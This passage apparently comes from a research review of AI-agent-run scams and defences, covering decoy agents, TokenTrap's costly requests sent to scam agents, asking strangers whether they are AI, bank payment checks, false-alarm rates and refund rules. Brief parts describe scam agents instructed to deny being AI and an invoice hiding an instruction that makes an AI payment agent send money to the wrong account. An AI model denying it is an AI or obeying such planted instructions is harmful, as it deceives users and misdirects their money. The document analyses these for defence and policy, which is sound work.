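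Basta and colleagues also calculated each model's Nash equilibrium, a mix of tactics for each side such that neither could do better by changing only its own. The decoys' choices were 29% to 80% closer to this equilibrium than random choices would have been. Random choice is a weak baseline, and the researchers derived the equilibrium from the same calls they were judging.

The most important difference from Satyam and colleagues' game is that Basta and colleagues' simulation leaves out the scammer's doubt about whether the victim is real. The decoy can therefore stall for 40 turns without raising suspicion. This makes the simulation useful for comparing delaying tactics, but not for finding out when a scammer's screening would defeat them.

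The two games also reward different things. Satyam and colleagues value a payment account as much as 50 turns of delay, which makes more sense if the scammer is a machine. Basta and colleagues estimate that a decoy conversation costs 10 to 30 cents in model usage. At half a cent a turn, 42 turns of Squire's marketplace chat would cost the two sides a total of 21 cents. A decoy that only keeps an agent talking could therefore cost its owner as much as it costs the scammer.

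### Making the agent do more work

Xing, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Your Token Is Gone*, propose TokenTrap, a system that sends a suspected scam agent a short request that takes a lot of computing to answer. The request is unrelated to the scam and reveals nothing about the victim. In the tests, it told the agent to solve a hard mathematical problem, check its answer, find the flaws and start again.

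TokenTrap first estimates whether its target is a single agent, a supervisor with several workers or a group of equals, and then chooses a task to suit. Model usage is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. TokenTrap ran each task for 50 rounds and compared the number of tokens used with that of a single ordinary reply, which used 536.

| Type of agent | Tokens used by TokenTrap | Multiple of one reply | Tokens used by a generic follow-up |
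|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1,333,546 | 2,487 | 1,310,624 |
| Supervisor and workers | 866,520 | 1,616 | 1,297,106 |
| Group of equals | 304,447 | 568 | 1,317,531 |

The multiples are so large mainly because they compare 50 rounds with one. Per round, they are about 50, 32 and 11. Fifty repeats of a generic request to continue used almost as many tokens as the tailored tasks with a single agent, and more with the other two types. But the tailored tasks took longer to process, up to 98 minutes for a single agent, which could matter to an operator with only one computer.

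The operator would lose little money. Even at $1 per million tokens, which is probably expensive for the small Qwen model in the tests, the largest of these conversations would cost $1.33. One $35 payment from a delivery-fee scam would cover 26 of them. If one target in 100 were a TokenTrap decoy, the average conversation would cost the operator an extra 1.3 cents. To break even, the operator would need about 1 payment in 1,200 conversations instead of about 1 in 2,300.

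There is also little reason to expect a real scam agent to cooperate for 50 rounds. Xing and colleagues built the agents they tested, and the group of equals included a sceptic whose role was to reject every answer. When they replaced such roles with cooperative ones and let the agents declare the task finished, token use fell by about 99%. A defender who can only send chat messages can't add such roles to a scammer's software. The researchers acknowledge they have not shown that TokenTrap makes scams less successful.

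### Asking "are you an AI?"

Someone chatting with a suspicious stranger usually has just one conversation to go on and no detection software. They can ask whether the stranger is an AI, but a denial is weak evidence that the stranger is human. In the *RealityTest* benchmark, models instructed to deny being AI admitted it only 3% to 27% of the time. If a user thinks there is an even chance that the stranger is such an agent, and a human would always deny being AI, the chance after a denial is still between 42% and 49%.

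Questions about everyday life may work better. Scammers test their targets this way, asking what they are having for breakfast or whether they are still at work, and requesting selfies. Early versions of Chatterbox failed some of these tests, for example by saying good morning in the evening or talking about weekend plans in the middle of the week. Its designers corrected these mistakes and gave each persona matching artificial selfies. A scam operator could do the same, so a wrong answer is much stronger evidence of an agent than a right answer is of a person.

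An odd request can also expose a careless agent. If a supposed beautician answers a maths problem with three pages of equations, the user has reason to suspect an AI. But a better agent would change the subject, as most people would. No published trial seems to have measured how often ordinary users identify scam agents this way.

A human scammer can pass all of these tests, so users are better off checking the story than trying to work out whether the writer is human. They can call the bank on the number printed on their card, or offer to collect the free furniture in person and pay nothing until they have seen it.

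## Payment checks, false alarms and combined signals

Whether an AI agent or a person talks to the victim, a scam earns nothing until the money reaches an account, wallet or courier that the operator controls. These payments are harder to detect than those made by a thief with a stolen password, because the real customer logs in and confirms them. The bank therefore has to find something wrong with the payment itself. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), 80.8% of the scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2026 involved transfers that victims made themselves.

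### What payment firms can check

The first chance to catch a scam payment comes when the customer enters the recipient's details. In a payee-name check, the customer's bank asks the recipient's bank whether the name matches the account, and shows the answer before the money leaves. A mismatch may stop someone who believes they are paying a well-known company. It is less likely to stop a romance scam victim, who may accept that the account belongs to the lover's accountant. If the victim expects to pay the shell company that owns the account, the name will match and the check won't help. The check also depends on names that recipients can't choose. In June 2026, Singapore's banks withdrew nicknames from the PayNow transfer service to stop scammers using them to pose as other people or organisations.

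The receiving firm can look for mule accounts, such as a new account that collects money from strangers and passes it on within minutes. These accounts seem to cluster at firms with weaker checks. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR*, which summarises British figures for the first half of 2024, reports that the fraud rate by value at smaller receiving firms was 41 times that of the 14 largest banking groups.

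A bank can also delay a payment that looks unusual. Since October 2025, Singapore's main retail banks have held or rejected a transfer if an account with at least S$50,000 would lose more than half its balance within 24 hours, according to CNA's *Banks could hold or stop transfers to fight fraud*. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs on banks' enhanced fraud surveillance safeguards against rapid account draining* (2025) explains that customers can't approve transfers in advance to avoid a hold, though recurring payments and many bills are exempt. An article published by Nanyang Technological University (NTU, 2025) quotes a member of DBS bank's anti-scam team as saying that "quite a number of customers" cancel the transfer themselves during the 24-hour hold.

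That is an encouraging impression, but not a measurement. The rule applies only when more than S$25,000 is leaving the account, whereas 69.5% of Singapore's scam cases involved losses under S$5,000. An agent could also spend the whole 24 hours reassuring the victim, so a phone call from the bank or a talk with a relative may matter more than the delay.

Cryptocurrency payments are irreversible, but most leave a public record. Investigators can follow the money from wallet to wallet until it reaches an exchange that knows its customer and can freeze the funds. In *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, Goh (2026), Singapore's senior minister of state for home affairs, says that a police team doing this work there recovered S$22.8 million in 1,800 cases in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the police froze just over S$8 million in cryptocurrency, about 12% of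 what victims lost in cryptocurrency, compared with about 26% for all other money. Some of the frozen money may have come from earlier scams, and victims don't necessarily get frozen money back.

### What Britain's refund rule achieved

The best measurement of payment checks comes from Britain. Since October 2024, payment firms there have had to refund most customers whom scammers trick into sending money within the country, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the value of these scams was about 21% (£73 million) lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration.

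Firms tightened many checks at once, including transaction monitoring, warnings, holds and mule detection, so we can't tell from the 21% which of them worked. The rule also applied to every firm at the same time, so there was no comparison group. Frontier Economics argues that the rule was at least partly responsible, because fraud fell most at the firms that had the most fraud to begin with. But firms with unusually high fraud in one year tend to move back towards the average anyway, which weakens this evidence.

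The estimate is also a poor guide to long romance-investment scams, because it counts only scams that victims reported within six months. The number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly in low-value purchase and advance-fee scams, which an agent could run most easily. Losses on international transfers, which the rule doesn't cover, were £39 million higher in 2025 than in 2023. That is more than half the size of the £73 million fall, though some of the increase might have happened without the rule. Sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of the claims they had to refund.

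### One scam in 10,000 conversations

Any detector also flags innocent people, and when scams are rare, these false alarms can greatly outnumber the scams. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a scam, and a detector catches 90% of scams but wrongly flags 1% of innocent conversations. Among a million conversations, it catches 90 of the 100 scams but also flags 9,999 innocent conversations, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged conversations is a scam.

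The assumed rate is realistic, at least for payments. After the refund rule began, scams took £116 of every £1 million sent through Britain's main instant-payment system, or about £1 in 8,600.

Requiring a second detector of the same quality to agree helps enormously, provided that the two make their mistakes independently.

| Detectors that must agree | Scams flagged, out of 100 | Innocent conversations flagged | Precision |
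|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Three | 73 | 1 | 99% |

A scam is 90 times as likely as an innocent conversation to set off each detector, so each flag multiplies the odds of a scam by 90. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, rise to about 1 to 111 after one flag and reach about 1 to 1.2 after two. But requiring both flags misses 19 scams, compared with ten for a single detector.

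Real detectors are rarely independent. Someone who has just moved to a new country may have a new phone number, a new bank account and a new messaging profile, and may send money abroad every month. Each of these facts looks slightly suspicious, but they all have the same innocent cause. Two language models that read the same transcript of a genuine bank's call about a stolen card are also likely to make the same mistake. The next table shows how quickly the benefit of combining two detectors disappears if the second repeats some of the first one's false alarms. It assumes the pair still catches 81 scams.

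| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second repeats | Innocent conversations flagged by both | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 45% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.6% |

A second detector is most useful if it looks at a different kind of evidence from the first. If a chat looks suspicious for an innocent reason, a second detector that reads the same chat is probably more likely to repeat the mistake than one that checks the history of the receiving account. No published study seems to have measured how often such detectors wrongly flag the same people.

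### What to do with a flag

The precision a detector needs depends on what happens to the people it flags. Suppose each scam would cost its victim $1,000, and a warning persuades one victim in ten to stop. With a single detector, the warnings save about 90 cents for every innocent person who sees one, which is probably worth a moment's annoyance. Blocking the payments instead would save $9 for every innocent person blocked, but that is far too little if one of them loses a flat because the deposit didn't arrive.

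Blocking payments is much easier to justify when two independent detectors flag them, because it then saves $810 per innocent person blocked. It is harder to justify for small scams. For example, blocking the $35 advance payments in Squire's furniture scam when only one detector flags them would save 32 cents per innocent person blocked.

People who see many false warnings may ignore a real one. A hold is stricter than a warning but less strict than a block, because the bank can release the money if the payment proves genuine. Holds still delay genuine payments, though. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan (2026), acknowledged in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* that a "substantial number of flagged transactions are ultimately legitimate". Banning an account can cost an honest trader their income, so a ban needs stronger evidence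 than a warning does, and the trader needs a quick way to appeal.

A bank could combine these responses by showing a warning after one signal, holding the payment and phoning the customer after a second signal from a different source, and blocking the payment only if the call or the recipient's bank confirmed the suspicion.

### Sharing signals between companies

The companies that hold different kinds of evidence need a way to combine it. Singapore has the most ambitious plan, a National Scams List through which the police will exchange details of suspicious accounts with banks, cryptocurrency firms, telecoms companies and online platforms. Parliament passed a law to support it on 9 September 2026, as Sun (2026), in *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws*, reported. Goh explained to parliament how the exchange would work:

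1. The police order a company to disable a suspicious account for up to 30 days, which they can extend once by up to 30 more.
2. They may share the account's details with other companies, which look for linked accounts on their own services.
3. A company that finds an account meeting the police's conditions must report it.
4. The police assess the report and can pass it on, which starts the process again.

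The law protects companies from liability if they act in good faith and with reasonable care. Without this protection, a bank that passed on a customer's details could face a claim for breach of confidence.

According to Goh, banks in a trial found an average of one more suspicious account for each one the police shared. The police brief makes the stronger claim that the banks found at least one more for every account, so the average is the safer figure. The Singapore Police Force's *Joint Operation Between The Anti-Scam Centre And Four Partners* (2026) reports that, in a separate project, the police and four banks exchanged information automatically and disrupted more than 900 scam attempts. Neither result includes the number of innocent customers the banks flagged.

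Sharing reports can also make weak evidence look strong. If a telecoms company flags a number and a bank then flags the number's owner for that reason, the police appear to have two signals but have only one. Each report should therefore separate what the company observed from what it heard from others.

An innocent person on the list could lose access to several services at once. The police won't notify people whose details they share, because that could alert scammers. But they will tell account holders about an order to disable their account, and the account holders can appeal or ask for money to cover daily expenses. In 2025, Singapore's major retail banks offered nearly 8,300 limited accounts to people whose ordinary accounts had been closed.

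In Britain, payment firms told Frontier Economics that efforts to make data sharing compulsory had stalled. Sharing is worth little until most firms take part, and small firms may pay more for it than they gain.

Companies that only supply AI models are not among the providers Goh listed. OpenAI and Anthropic already share findings voluntarily, but a formal scheme could use information that only a model provider is likely to have, such as a record of one agent giving the same bank account number to 30 people. The provider could send the bank that number without any of the conversations, and the bank could check it against a different kind of evidence, the account's history.

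### Who pays when detection fails

Companies have more reason to share signals if they bear the losses. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of the money they lost, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026. That figure appears to cover only claims that fall under Britain's reimbursement rule. Frontier Economics puts the share at 65% for all scams in which customers sent the money themselves, including payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which the rule excludes.

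Firms may also deduct up to £100 from each claim, so a victim who paid a $70 delivery fee may get nothing. The platforms where scammers find their victims don't contribute to refunds under the rule. In its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), the Payment Systems Regulator plans to consult in December 2026 on collecting annual data about those platforms, with a decision in May 2027.

EU law already protects customers when a thief takes their money. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) describes an October ruling on a Polish woman who entered her login details on a fake bank website and lost about €700. Her bank had to refund her immediately, even if she had been grossly negligent, but it could try to recover the money from her later. This rule doesn't help people who approve a payment because someone deceived them.

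A new EU regulation would extend refunds to customers tricked into paying by a scammer posing as their bank, if they report the fraud to the bank and the police. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* adds that receiving firms would have to freeze suspicious payments. Platforms that ignored reports of fraudulent content could have to repay the banks. EU governments adopted the package on 29 October 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*. Parliament's final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The regulation will start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication, so mid-2028 at the earliest. The new refund would cover customers deceived by a voice agent claiming to be their bank, but not those deceived by one posing as a lover.

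Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework ties compensation for certain phishing scams to whether banks and telecoms companies met their duties. Banks have five main duties and telecoms companies have three. If they meet all of them, the customer bears the whole loss, according to the New Straits Times' *Singapore banks to block suspicious transactions over RM82,000 in anti-scam move* (2024).

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers more stages of a scam. The Australian Treasury (2026) applied it in May to banks, telecoms companies and key digital platforms. Most duties begin on 31 March 2027, according to the financial regulator ASIC's page *Scams Prevention Framework*. Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation* explains that companies will have to take "reasonable steps" against scams, and that detailed codes will define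 those steps. The codes are still being developed. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026) reports that penalties can reach A$50 million per breach, and that draft rules would refund verified losses below A$3,000 without a full investigation. These refunds would give companies a reason to stop the small scams that Britain's £100 deduction lets them ignore.

A bank that must refund victims whatever precautions it took has a reason to keep improving its detectors, but also to block too many honest payments. A bank that only has to complete a list of duties may stop improving its detectors once it has done so, even if scammers have changed their methods.

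Britain's rules also assume that the scammer deceived a person. RUSI gives the example of a small business whose AI agent pays invoices. A fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice, and the agent sends the money to the wrong account. The business might get no refund, because the bank could argue that the owner authorised the agent to pay, and the refund rule requires someone to have deceived the *consumer*.

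### The missing test

Criminals often withdraw stolen money before banks freeze the account, according to *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (Kim, Gim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who include members of South Korea's national police, designed a set of AI agents to pass information between citizens, police, banks and security teams. The small models they trained for it beat older commercial ones on nine language tasks, such as summarising emergency calls and extracting account numbers. They did not test whether the system would help banks freeze money sooner, so the paper does not show that better coordination saves money.

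A joint test would mix realistic scams with lawful traffic and let detectors at every point try to stop the scams. Volunteers would agree to use a messaging app, a phone line and a payment account holding the researchers' money. Over several months, alongside their ordinary contacts, some would hear from scam agents and others from human actors running the same scams. The lawful traffic would need to include cases that confuse detectors, such as real courtships, companion apps, sales agents, personal assistants and genuine calls from banks.

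The researchers would randomly assign volunteers to have no detectors, one detector or several that share signals. They would measure how much less money each group with detectors lost than the group without, and count a delayed payment as a loss if the volunteer eventually sent it. They would also count the innocent people who saw a warning, waited for a payment or lost an account, and report each number separately because the harms are different. Comparing the agents with the actors would show which detectors depend on human habits. The scammers should also be able to adapt between rounds, because real scammers would.

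Measuring false alarms would take the most data. When one conversation in 10,000 is a scam, a system that catches 90% of scams can wrongly flag only about one innocent conversation in 11,000 if half its flags are to be right. To be 95% confident that a system meets that standard, researchers would need to test it on about 33,000 innocent conversations with no false alarms. A thousand volunteers could supply 33 each, but more conversations would be needed because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. Adnan and colleagues' main test of their scam detector included 150 innocent conversations.

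A test with about 200 scams would be enough to estimate a 90% detection rate to within roughly four percentage points. Scams would be far more common in the test than in real life, so the researchers would have to recalculate precision for a realistic scam rate.

Banks could start with a simpler experiment on real customers. A bank unsure whether to hold payments above £2,000 or £5,000 could randomly assign customers to one of the two limits, then compare losses and complaints. This would provide the comparison group that the British evaluation lacked, and nobody would have to run a scam.
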